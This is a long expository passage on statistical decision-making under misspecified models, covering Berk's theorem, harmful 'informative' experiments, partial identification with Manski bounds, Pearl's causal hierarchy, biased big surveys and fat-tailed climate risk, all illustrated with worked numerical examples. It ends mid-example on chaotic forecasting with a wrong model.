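KL divergence measures how well a candidate predicts the data, and it heavily penalises a candidate that gives a common outcome a low probability. The 90% candidate predicts one failure in ten, and the official sees four. But to choose a policy, she only needs to know whether the new one succeeds more than 55% of the time, and only the 90% candidate gets this right. The data will lead her to the worse policy whenever the true success rate is between 55% and about 69%.

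*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters. The extension requires technical conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual conditions are not enough.

When two candidate models are equally close to the truth, a person can become very confident without ever settling on either. Suppose she tosses a fair coin and considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Her odds between them depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which makes larger and larger swings above and below zero. After 1,000 tosses she will usually be more than 99% sure of one possibility, and if she keeps tossing long enough she will become equally sure of the other.

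Candidate models can also tie because they make identical predictions. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that beliefs then favour explanations that need fewer exact coincidences, or coincidences that can be slightly off without spoiling the fit. For example, a worker with a poor career might have no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she might have ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. The second explanation needs two coincidences rather than one, so her initial beliefs place far less probability near it. She comes to blame herself, although both explanations fit her record perfectly. An arbitrarily small error in the model can change which explanation beliefs favour.

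### When the most informative experiment does the most harm

Statisticians often choose the experiment with the largest expected information gain, which is the mutual information between its result and the unknown quantity. They use the same model to calculate this gain and to interpret the result. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that a wrong model can therefore distort both the choice of experiment and the interpretation of its result.

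Callahan and Catanach (2026) show in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* that when the true model is not among those considered, the designs ranked as most informative can do harm by amplifying the model's bias and producing confident but incorrect conclusions. In this case, Blackwell's guarantee that an experiment is worth at least as much as any noisier version of it no longer holds.

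Suppose the doctor from the earlier sections believes that one test is right 80% of the time and another 60%, when both are no better than a coin toss. She expects 0.24 bits of information from the first and 0.02 from the second. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a measure of the information actually gained. For the doctor, this is the logarithm of the probability she gives the patient's actual condition after the test divided by the probability she gave it before, averaged over what really happens. A negative value means that her beliefs were better, on average, before the test. The supposed 80% test scores −0.28 bits and the supposed 60% test −0.02. Only the first test, which she prefers, harms her patients, because the second never changes her choice of treatment.

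The doctor could not calculate this measure, because it requires the true model. Catanach and Das suggest using a set of plausible alternatives, or checking how quickly the gain shrinks as the truth moves away from the model. Callahan and Catanach give axioms that justify the measure as a penalty for wrong conclusions, and derive another measure that penalises errors in the model itself.

Tang and colleagues show that when the model is wrong, data can help or hurt, depending on whether they push the estimate in the same direction as the model's bias. Suppose the best available candidate overestimates some quantity by 3. If the data lead to an estimate 2 higher than that candidate's, the squared error is 25. If the estimate is 2 lower, the squared error is 1. Tang and colleagues therefore look for data that are informative, counteract the bias, and resemble the cases in which people will use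 the model. In their experiments, this worked better than looking only for informative data.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows when more informative data is guaranteed not to hurt if the person collecting it doesn't choose the act. For instance, a company may run a drug trial whose results a regulator will judge by a fixed rule. When the rule depends only on the correct probabilities given the data, more informative data never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. Equivalently, its expected utility must be convex, as it is for someone who always picks the best act.

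Suppose the doctor's hospital allows treatment 1 only when the probability of X is at least 65%, although the correct threshold is 57%. Without a test the probability is 70%, so patients get treatment 1 and an average utility of 7. A test that really is right 60% of the time lowers the probability to 61% after a Y result. The rule then requires treatment 2, and average utility falls to 6.76. The condition fails because expected utility under the rule drops from 6.5 to 5.4 as the probability falls below 65%. A test that is right 80% of the time does no harm, because its results never leave the probability between 57% and 65%.

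Iqbal and Rainforth point out that preferring less data can be rational here, because the doctor's beliefs and aims are sound and only the rule is flawed. They treat the failure that Callahan and Catanach found as a special case in which the flawed rule is the experimenter's own inference.

### Mistakes that reinforce themselves

So far the official has observed the new policy whether or not she uses it. If she can only observe it by using it, a single early failure is enough to make her stop. That failure raises the odds of the 40% candidate to 6 to 1, and she goes back to the old policy once they pass 7 to 3. She then gets no more evidence about the new policy.

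*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, describes where such learning can end up. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a person's behaviour is best given her beliefs, and she believes only in candidates that best fit the data her behaviour produces. If behaviour settles, it settles on such an equilibrium. The official cannot settle on the new policy, because its results favour the 40% candidate, under which the old policy is better. She can settle on the old policy, because she learns nothing about the new policy from the old one's results and can keep believing that the new policy succeeds 40% of the time.

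A person with a wrong model may never settle on one action. Jin cites a result from Yaw Nyarko (1991) in which the person switches between actions forever because the data from each one make another look better. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) adapts Berk's result to such cases. Beliefs concentrate on the candidate models that come close to the best fit for the mixture of actions taken so far, and that mixture may keep changing.

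Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack's *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018) describes a mistake that grows as a person responds to it. Someone who overestimates her own ability blames her disappointing results on something else. She adjusts her behaviour accordingly, and her results get worse, which seems to confirm her explanation.

Suppose a team leader's output is her ability plus her team's quality, minus 0.02 times the square of the gap between how much she delegates and the team's quality. Her ability and the team's quality are both 50, but she is certain that her ability is 58. She starts out rating the team correctly, so she delegates 50, which is ideal. Her output is 100 instead of the 108 she expected, so she concludes that the team's quality is only about 43. She delegates less, output falls to 99, and she lowers her estimate to 41. This continues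 until she rates the team at 40 and delegates 40, when her output is 98, exactly what she expects.

She would have done better to ignore the evidence, since her original estimate of the team was correct. Her usual results now match her expectations exactly, so comparing the two can't reveal the error. But if she delegated 50 again, she would expect an output of 96 and get 100.

People who interpret the same evidence through different models can also end up disagreeing more. Suppose a second official believes that the new policy succeeds either 30% or 70% of the time and considers the two rates equally likely. Before seeing any data, she expects a 50% success rate, while her colleague expects 65%. After both see the same 12 successes and 8 failures, she gives odds of about 30 to 1 that the rate is 70%, and her colleague gives 100 to 1 that it is 40%. The gap between their estimates grows from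 15 percentage points to almost 30, and each now recommends the policy that the other preferred at the start. More results of the same kind will make both more certain.

### Checking the model against the data

Bayes's rule compares the candidates only with one another, so a candidate that fits the data poorly can still receive a high probability if the others fit even worse. The official could instead check whether either candidate fits the data at all. If the rate were 40%, she would see 60 or more successes in 100 cases less than once in 20,000 tries. If it were 90%, seeing 60 or fewer would be even less likely. Either her list is wrong or she has seen an extremely unlikely result.

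However, it takes more data to detect that both candidates are wrong than to become confident in one of them. If the rate were 40%, 12 or more successes in 20 cases would still happen about 6% of the time, which most people would not find alarming. Yet after those 20 cases, the odds between her two candidates are already 100 to 1. She should therefore be wary of acting on a high probability until she has enough data to test whether either candidate fits.

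Some errors show up only when someone runs the right experiment, as with the team leader. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, give a simple case with two experiments. Experiment A measures an unknown number. The researcher's model predicts that experiment B will give zero, apart from noise, whatever that number is. If B gives something else, a researcher who always picks the experiment that should reveal most about the number will keep running A and never discover the error. Comparing candidates won't help, because they all make the same wrong prediction about B.

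Ma and colleagues built an automated system that proposes a change to the model together with an experiment to test whether the change is needed. A rival model predicts each result before it comes in. The system then calculates the ratio of how well the rival predicted the results to how well the best candidate in the current class can fit them all in hindsight. It abandons the class only when this ratio reaches a threshold that limits the chance of rejecting a correct class, however long the testing continues.

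In a test on 400 simulated systems, with 32 experiments allowed for each, the method found the exact mechanism in 89.5% of them. A method that chose experiments for which the existing candidates predicted different results found it in 57.75%. In another 200 systems, the true mechanism was outside anything the first method could propose. It correctly reported that its library was inadequate in 88% of these and accepted a wrong model in 5.5%. This is good evidence that a machine can detect when the true model is missing from those it can consider. But the simulations covered a limited range of mechanisms, and a scientist whose theory omits something may have no rival model to suggest where to look.

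### Considering more models

The official could also have started with a longer list. Suppose she considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The table gives the chance that she chooses the new policy, which is the better one.

| Cases observed | She considers only 40% and 90% | She considers every rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 25% | 60% |
| 100 | 4% | 82% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 99.9% |

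With no data, the longer list leads her to choose the wrong policy, because she expects the new policy to succeed only half the time. But the longer list also lets her use data to correct a bad early decision.

Longer lists of candidate mechanisms take more work. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, a method that started with a much larger library of mechanisms fitted 422 candidate models per system, while their own method fitted 46. The larger-library method found the exact mechanism in 77% of cases, less often than theirs did.

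Adding models to the list also helps only if the new ones capture something relevant that the others miss. If the new policy works in cities and fails in the countryside, no single success rate describes it, however many rates the official considers. She could add a term for location, but only if she suspects that location matters. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) similarly criticises several methods for dealing with misspecification as at best a partial solution, because they depend on the modeller being able to build a better model.

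### Learning more cautiously

Generalised Bayesian updating changes how strongly, or in what way, the data affect beliefs. Ordinary updating multiplies each candidate model's probability by the probability that model gave to the data. The generalised version instead multiplies it by exp(−ω × loss) (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025, *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*). The loss measures how badly the model fits the data, and the learning rate ω controls how much the data count. The two methods are the same when ω is 1 and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the data.

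*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) derives a version with the ordinary loss and ω below 1. It imagines an opponent who can distort the model, up to a fixed KL divergence, to make an experiment as uninformative as possible. The best response is to give the data less weight.

This wouldn't prevent the official's mistake. If she halves the weight, 20 typical cases produce odds of 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1 in favour of 40%, and she still goes back to the old policy. A lower weight would delay the mistake further, but the data would still favour 40%.

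A different loss can change which rate she is led to. If the true rate were 67%, the ordinary loss would still lead her to 40%, but squared error would lead her to 90%, and so to the better policy. At the actual rate of 60%, both losses favour 40%. The method is more useful when the model is roughly right but some of the data are bad. Barlas and colleagues simulated a search for two objects based on the strength of their signals, with some readings corrupted. Generalised Bayesian design found both objects, but the ordinary version did not. They warn that there are few methods for choosing the learning rate before any data exist.

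### Choosing when every model is suspect

A person may have to act before she can improve her model. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for someone who has a set of models but fears that all of them are wrong. To evaluate an act, she considers every probability distribution, including ones that none of her models describes. For each, she takes the act's expected utility and adds a penalty for how far the distribution is from her nearest model. The act's value is the lowest total. In the most tractable version, it is

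V(act) = min over p of [expected utility under p + λ × KL divergence of p from the nearest model].

A smaller λ means more fear of misspecification, because distant distributions then carry a smaller penalty.

Suppose a third official has a single model in which the new policy succeeds 60% of the time, and she has no doubt that the old policy succeeds 55% of the time. With λ = 5, the new policy is worth about 0.58, so she adopts it. With λ = 1, it is worth about 0.48, so she keeps the old one. When λ = 1, the new policy succeeds only 36% of the time under the distribution that determines its value.

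When λ is infinite, only her own models count, and the rule becomes gamma-maximin, the worst-case rule from the urn example. The rule protects her against models that are too optimistic, but the first official, whose models are 40% and 90%, has a worst model that is too pessimistic. She would value the new policy at 0.4 or less whatever λ she used, so she would keep the old policy from the start and never get the extra 0.05.

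Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from axioms about a cautious person's preferences. The axioms give her a possible reason to use this kind of penalty, but she still has to decide how much to fear that her models are wrong.

### What a better model is worth

The first official cannot work out whether improving her model is worthwhile, because the true rate is not on her list. After 20 typical cases, she gives the 90% rate a probability of about 1%. She calculates that perfect information about the new policy is worth only about 0.003, the small chance that she is wrong times the 0.35 she would then gain, whereas a correct model would actually gain her 0.05.

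Eilat and Eliaz (2025), in *Rational Misspecification*, ask how someone in this position could judge what a better model is worth. She usually has no reliable probabilities for what that model would turn out to be, so they look for the most it could be worth to her. For every model consistent with what she correctly knows, she calculates her regret, which is how much better the best act under that model would be than the act she now plans. The largest regret is the most she should pay for a better model.

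This limit depends on what she already knows. If someone knows how x is related to y and how y is related to z, she can ignore any model of all three that contradicts those relationships. The official's 20 cases rule out only rates of exactly 0 and 100%, so the new policy might succeed almost every time. The most she should pay is therefore about 0.45, the difference between 100% and 55%. That is nine times what she would gain from the correct model. If the correct model costs more than 0.45, she can reasonably refuse it, and Eilat and Eliaz would call her rationally misspecified. At any lower price, she can't use the limit to decide whether to buy it.

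Sometimes the limit is zero. If the new policy could reach only half the people it was meant for, it could succeed at most 50% of the time. The old policy would then be best under every model consistent with what she knows, so she would have no reason to pay for a better model, however wrong her own was.

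## Which uncertainties remain however much data of the same kind arrives?

The official in the last section could have corrected her mistake with a longer list of success rates and enough cases. But no number of cases can settle some other questions, even for someone whose list includes the true answer, because several answers predict exactly the same data.

Suppose the official now runs a job-training course. Half of the unemployed people in her district choose to take it. Within a year, 60% of them find work, compared with 50% of the other half. She wants to know how much higher employment would be if everyone took the course than if nobody did.

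### Sampling error and identification

If her figures come from 1,000 people, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. With a million people, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points. More data can make this sampling error as small as she likes. But the people who signed up may already have been keener to work, so even a perfectly measured gap might not be the effect of the course.

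Economists call this second problem identification. They ask whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the quantity of interest. To separate this problem from sampling error, Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, assumes that the researcher knows the whole distribution her data come from and asks what she still could not infer.

In 1990 the economist Charles Manski calculated the range of effects consistent with records like the official's. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives his result by separating recorded outcomes from unobserved ones. The people who took the course and found work make up 30% of the district (0.5 × 0.6). If the other half had taken it too, anywhere from none to all of them might have found work, so employment would have been between 30% and 80%. By the same reasoning, employment would have been between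 25% and 75% if nobody had taken the course. The effect of the course therefore lies between 30 − 75 = −45 points and 80 − 25 = +55 points, whatever the sample size.

Before she had any data, the effect could have been anything from −100 to +100 points. The records halve that range to 100 points, but more records of the same kind won't narrow it further. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the width of the range always equals the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes. It also mentions that William Cochran tried the same idea on missing survey answers in 1953 and gave it up as too conservative. Breaking the records down by age or education doesn't narrow the range either. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) calculates separate ranges for patients with different recorded characteristics, but under its formulas each range is still 100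 points wide.

The official can narrow the range only by making assumptions. Molinari recommends starting from the data alone and then reporting how each added assumption changes the range.

| What the official assumes | Effect of the course (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −45 to +55 |
| The course never costs anyone a job | 0 to +55 |
| Those who enrolled would do at least as well as the others, with or without the course | −45 to +10 |
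| Both of the above | 0 to +10 |
| People enrolled as if at random | +10 |

She cannot tell from her records which row to believe. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against choosing a model because it makes the answer identifiable, and the last row is tempting for that reason.

The official may still have to act. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) defines the set of treatments that could be best given the bounds. Without assumptions, her set includes both training everyone and training nobody. Training everyone could leave employment up to 45 points lower than the better choice would, and training nobody could leave it up to 55 points lower. If she trains a randomly chosen 55% of people, the largest possible shortfall drops to about 25 points. Comparing the trained and untrained groups afterwards would also show her the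 course's effect.

### Different causes, identical records

The official can explain her records in at least three ways.

| Explanation | Effect of training everyone instead of nobody |
|---|---|
| People enrol more or less at random, and the course raises the chance of work from 50% to 60% | +10 points |
| The course does nothing, but 55% of people with a job lined up enrol, against 44% of those without one | 0 |
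| Only the more motivated half enrol. The course takes time away from job-hunting and lowers everyone's chance by 20 points, from 80% to 60% for the motivated and from 50% to 30% for the rest | −20 points |

Under each explanation, 30% of people enrol and find work, and 20% enrol but don't find work. The other 50% don't enrol, and half of them find work. Any given set of records is therefore as probable under one explanation as under another, so Bayes's rule leaves the odds between the explanations unchanged. More records leave a person exactly as unsure about the cause as she was at first, whereas in the cases that Berk's theorem covers, data can make her certain of something false.

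### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into a hierarchy. Observational questions are about what we see, such as how likely someone who took the course is to have a job. Interventional questions are about what would happen if we acted, such as how many people would have jobs if the official made everyone take the course. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if the past had been different, such as whether a particular woman who took the course and found work would have found it anyway.

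*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three kinds from a structural causal model, which is a list of mechanisms that each set one variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Running the mechanisms as they stand gives the observational probabilities. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged, which gives the interventional probabilities.

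In one example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. All resistant patients who take a drug survive, and all others who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant people have. As a result, 74% of those who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But only the resistant 25% would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3).

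Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, the observational probabilities do not determine all the interventional ones, and the interventional probabilities do not determine all the counterfactual ones. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from the continuous range of possibilities has zero probability of being an exception. They add that neither data nor computing time will help a reasoner who can only express questions at the lower level. In the other direction, counterfactual facts determine interventional ones, which in turn determine observational ones, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains.

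The theorem concerns what data alone can settle, so it doesn't rule out causal conclusions from data combined with other knowledge. It also doesn't show that the remaining uncertainty is always large enough to affect a decision.

Experiments also leave some questions open. A perfect trial of the drug would find that 25% of patients survive with it and 40% without. A drug that kills 15% of patients and saves nobody would produce those figures, and so would one that kills 40% and saves 25%. In the example it kills 22.5% and saves 7.5%, but repeating the trial would never reveal this, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The survival rates are enough to choose a single policy for everyone, but a doctor who wants to know which patients to treat needs to measure something else, such as resistance.

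### When the missing structure changes the choice

*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) also uses the example of a training course, where training may lead to jobs or good job prospects may lead people to train. Suppose the official gives the first possibility a probability of 60% and values each extra person in work at $10,000. If training leads to jobs, a place on the course raises the chance of work by 10 percentage points, so it is worth $1,000. If it doesn't, the place is worth nothing. On average, a place is worth $600.

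Kaptein says that people commonly pick the more likely explanation and act as though it were certain. The official would then expand the course whenever a place costs less than $1,000. If she averages over the explanations, she expands it only below $600. Her uncertainty about which explanation is right therefore affects the decision only when a place costs between $600 and $1,000. More generally, Kaptein finds that averaging matters most when neither explanation is close to certain, the two imply very different effects, and the loss depends strongly on the size of the effect.

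In 6,400 simulation runs, averaging gave lower losses overall than picking one structure, and its advantage was largest in small samples. But Kaptein generated the data with curved relationships or uneven noise, which some methods can use to infer which variable is the cause. He says no existing method estimates these probabilities well when the treatment is yes-or-no. So the official's 60% would have to be her own judgement.

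He also warns that averaging can fail when two structures call for large actions in opposite directions and anything in between is useless. This objection applies to averaging the actions themselves. If the official instead chooses the action with the lowest average loss, as Kaptein's formal definition of his method requires, she will never pick the useless one in the middle.

### When the next cases may differ from the last

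Even complete knowledge of past cases may leave several possibilities open for future ones. *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (Cheng, 2022) considers someone who follows the worst-case rule from the urn example and uses data to shorten her list of possible processes. Cheng proves that if the shortened list still contains more than one possibility for the future, there is at most one under which her decisions are guaranteed to be at least as good as before in every problem.

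Suppose a film service doesn't know whether its next viewers will be mostly teenagers, parents or pensioners.

| | Teenagers | Parents | Pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Film B | 3 | 3 | 0 |

When all three audiences are possible, the service chooses film A because its worst payoff is 2, against 0 for film B. If data correctly rule out pensioners, film B's worst payoff rises to 3, against 2 for film A, so the service switches to B. If the viewers turn out to be teenagers, the switch lowers the payoff from 8 to 3, even though the information was correct.

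Cheng also shows that, as long as the shortened list still covers the truth, using the data never hurts when the choice is between one uncertain act and one with a fixed payoff. Under the same condition, the decision maker in any other problem still expects at least the worst-case value she could have counted on without data.

However, some standard methods can discard the true explanation. In Cheng's main example, a service recommends either a standard film, which half of all viewers like, or a personalised one. If the personalised film suits a group, each viewer likes it with a probability of at least 60%, which can vary from person to person. If it doesn't, each likes it with a probability of one third. Suppose it doesn't suit them, and a third like it. Maximum likelihood keeps whichever explanation gives the data the highest probability. Here, that explanation is that the film suits the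 group, everyone who liked it was certain to, and everyone else had a 60% chance of liking it but didn't. After 1,000 viewers, this explanation makes the data more than 100 billion times as probable as the truth does. The service therefore recommends the personalised film, which a third of viewers like, when half would have liked the standard one.

Cheng's remedy is to keep only the explanations whose average predicted share of likes is close to the observed share, which rules out a good match here. He says Bayesian updating can fail in the same way, but whether it does depends heavily on the prior. For example, someone might start with even odds of a good match and assume that, if the match is good, each viewer's chance of liking the film is independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 60% to 100%. She would then expect a good match to please 80% of viewers, so when only a third like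 the film, she would soon conclude that it is a bad match.

### Large samples that are not random

A survey can go wrong in a similar way, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the resulting error. In a survey of vaccination, let Y be 1 for each vaccinated person and 0 for everyone else, let R be 1 for each person who answers and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the share of the population who answer.

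1. The average of R × Y over the whole population is the share who are vaccinated and answer. Dividing it by f gives the survey's estimate.
2. The true rate is the average of Y. The error is therefore (average of RY − f × average of Y) / f, and the part in brackets is the covariance of R and Y.
3. A covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)).
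4. The error is therefore ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of Y.

In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance. In other samples, even a very small ρ can make an estimate much less accurate. The squared error of a random sample of m people is typically about σ²/m, so a flawed sample is only as accurate as a random sample of about f / ((1 − f)ρ²) people. Meng estimated that polls before the 2016 American election had gathered about 2.3 million responses, around 1% of eligible voters, and that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and responding was about 0.005 in magnitude. By this formula, the combined responses were about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

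Bradley and colleagues applied the formula in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021). One survey gathered about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 every two weeks. Compared with official figures for May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census survey by 14. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a week and more careful recruitment, gave reliable estimates.

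Bradley and colleagues show that a survey of 250,000 people can be no more accurate than a random sample of 10. The arithmetic is simple: if 60% of adults have had a dose, σ² is 0.24, and 0.24 / 0.17² is about 8. The correlation behind such an error is only about 0.01. That sounds negligible, but with one adult in a thousand responding, it means that vaccinated adults are a little over twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated ones. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would leave this ratio unchanged, and the 17-point error with it, while the reported margin of error shrank to about a third. (In the formula, ρ rises along with f and cancels the gain.)

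Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who worked on the Facebook survey, replied that its main purpose was to track changes over time and differences between places. A constant bias would do little harm to such comparisons, but the overestimate grew as the vaccination campaign went on. Researchers could measure the overestimate only by comparing the survey with the official count of doses, which is a different kind of data.

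### Catastrophes beyond the data

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that more data reduce the uncertainty, but no finite amount removes the part that matters most.

Suppose that shocks to the logarithm of a country's consumption follow a normal distribution centred on zero, but nobody knows its spread. If people knew the spread, they would put the probability of a loss five times the typical size at about 1 in 3.5 million. If they had to estimate the spread from only ten past shocks, they would need to allow for it being larger than it looks, and a standard Bayesian calculation would give about 1 in 3,700. With 100 past shocks, it would give about 1 in 800,000.

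The resulting distribution has a fat tail, which means that extreme losses become less likely only slowly as they get larger. Under utility functions that economists often use, the harm grows exponentially with the size of the shock, faster than the probability falls. Expected harm is therefore infinite, however many observations people have. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem and argued that ordinary cost–benefit analysis of climate change can mislead because it leaves out or plays down the tail.

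William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result needs special conditions, including harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The example supports him. Suppose that harm is proportional to 1 divided by consumption, a typical shock is about 10%, and there are ten past observations. Larger losses then contribute less to expected harm until consumption falls to about one sixty-thousandth of its present level, or $1 a year for a person who now spends $60,000. The contribution starts to grow only beyond that point.

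Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that a thin tail can justify as much spending on prevention as a fat one if there is a limit to how much an extra dollar can be worth to someone very poor. Weitzman didn't think society should pay an infinite amount. His theorem includes a lower limit on consumption, linked to the value people place on survival, and expected harm grows without bound as that limit falls towards zero.

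The replies show that the infinity is not a practical guide. But how much to spend on prevention may still depend on where someone sets that limit, and past data provide very little evidence about where to set it.

### Experiments, other data and open assumptions

The official can answer her question by tossing a coin to decide who takes the course. Apart from the course, the two groups then differ only by luck, and 1,000 people are enough to measure the effect to within about 6 points.

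If she can't decide who attends, she might still randomise who is invited. Suppose she invites a random half of the district, and 80% of them take the course, compared with 20% of the others. In both halves, 60% of those who take the course find work, as do 50% of those who don't. If the invitation affects employment only by persuading people to attend, she can calculate Manski's bounds in each half and keep the tighter ones. Between 48% and 68% would find work if everyone took the course, and between 40% and 60% if nobody did. The effect is now between −12 and +28 percentage points. If the bounds from the two halves hadn't overlapped, she would have known that her assumption about the invitation was false.

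She can be more precise about part of the population. If the letter discourages nobody from taking the course, it changed the choice of 60% of people, and the course raised their employment by 10 points on average. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach principled but objects to reporting only the bounds, because data that show a clear benefit to this kind of group and data that show none can produce the same bounds. It recommends reporting both the bounds and the average effect on this group.

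Recording the right extra variable can also help. In the drug example, a doctor who knew which patients were resistant could compare patients with the same resistance status and recover the true 25% and 40%. To trust the comparison, she would have to assume that nothing else affects both who gets the drug and who survives. More generally, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) state in *Causal Inference* that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those for describing associations. Bareinboim and colleagues draw such assumptions as a diagram whose arrows show what may affect what, so critics can dispute a particular arrow. They then use a set of rules, the do-calculus, to derive the effects of interventions where the diagram and the data allow it.

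Enough data can make up for some gaps in understanding. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, describe a farmer testing two fertilisers. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can apply them together and learn about both from a single trial. The value of this knowledge first rises with the number of observations, then falls, and reaches zero when observations are unlimited, because he could then learn each fertiliser's effect without it. He could do so because he chooses what to apply. An official who only reads records of other people's choices to enrol in a programme cannot make up for not knowing why they enrolled by reading more records.

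### Can a machine learn what causes what?

Litowitz and colleagues use Pearl's distinction to support their doubts about causal knowledge in language models. They regard any causal reasoning such a model displays as derived from observed patterns, whereas a physician or an engineer intervenes and changes what happens. They call this "a structural boundary between statistical inference and causal intervention" and say that greater scale will not remove it. Pearl (2018) made a narrower claim, that learning systems using only associations cannot do seven tasks that the tools of causal modelling can accomplish. His claim does not rule out a machine that does these tasks by using those tools.

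If a machine has only records like the official's, the hierarchy theorem supports Litowitz and colleagues. Ten billion more such records would leave the range at −45 to +55. But text can also report the results of experiments. If the official publishes the results of her coin-toss trial, a system that reads the report can learn the effect of the course without running the trial, because the words it observes describe an intervention. Litowitz and colleagues include experiments among the human activities that produce training data, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no amount of reading could teach a system the effects of interventions.

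Systems can also learn by acting. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, at the interventional level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places multi-armed bandits at the same level. These are programs that learn which of several options works best by trying them. The system from the last section wasn't limited to passive records either, because it chose its own experiments, though only in simulation.

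The theorem's limit depends on the data and assumptions available, and it applies equally to people and machines. A defender of Litowitz and colleagues could object that published reports are a poor substitute for experiments. The reports cover only the trials that people chose to run and publish, so they are a self-selected sample with the problems Meng describes. A result from one district may not hold in another, and a model might repeat that a course works without being able to predict the effect of a course twice as long. These are good reasons to distrust a system's causal claims, but a human reading the same reports would also face the first two problems, and the third depends on the particular model's abilities.

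## Can unlimited computing power make up for a wrong model?

The official in the last section could not learn the effect of her course from more records of the same kind. More computing power can likewise fail to help a forecaster whose equations are wrong, because a computer works out what the equations imply whether or not they are right. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that when a system is nonlinear, even a slight error in the equations can make a forecast useless for decisions, however fast the computer.

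### The demon and his apprentices

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being, now known as Laplace's demon, that could calculate the whole future. The demon has unlimited computing power, observes the present exactly and knows the true equations. Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices with the same computing power. The senior apprentice still knows the true equations, but her observations are slightly inexact. The freshman's observations are inexact too, and his equations are slightly wrong.

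The apprentices have to forecast the number of fish in a pond. Let r be that number as a share of the most the pond can hold. The freshman uses a standard equation called the logistic map, in which next week's r is 4r(1 − r). The true rule is

next week's r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two rules never differ by more than half a percentage point over a single week. The gap is widest when the pond is about 85% full, where the freshman predicts 50.0% for the following week and the true figure is 49.5%.

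The logistic map is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point grow until they dominate the forecast (the butterfly effect). The senior apprentice therefore forecasts probabilities. She takes 1,024 starting populations consistent with her observations, runs each one forward, and counts how many end up in each of 32 equal ranges. Her forecast becomes vaguer with time, but it stays as informative as her observations allow. The freshman does the same with his own equation.

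After two and four weeks, their forecasts look much alike. After eight weeks they hardly overlap, and the freshman considers the true outcome very unlikely. Frigg and colleagues repeated the eight-week forecast from 2,048 random starting points. The freshman's probabilities were similar to the senior's in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the KL divergence between the two forecasts was at least 7 (using natural logarithms), so the outcomes he expected were typically over 1,000 times as probable under his forecast as under hers.

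He already has unlimited computing power, so more of it cannot help. Perfect observation would not help either. Suppose he knows that the pond is exactly 30% full:

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshman's forecast | 30% | 84% | 54% | 2% | 32% | 45% | 4% |
| True population | 30% | 84% | 54% | 3% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

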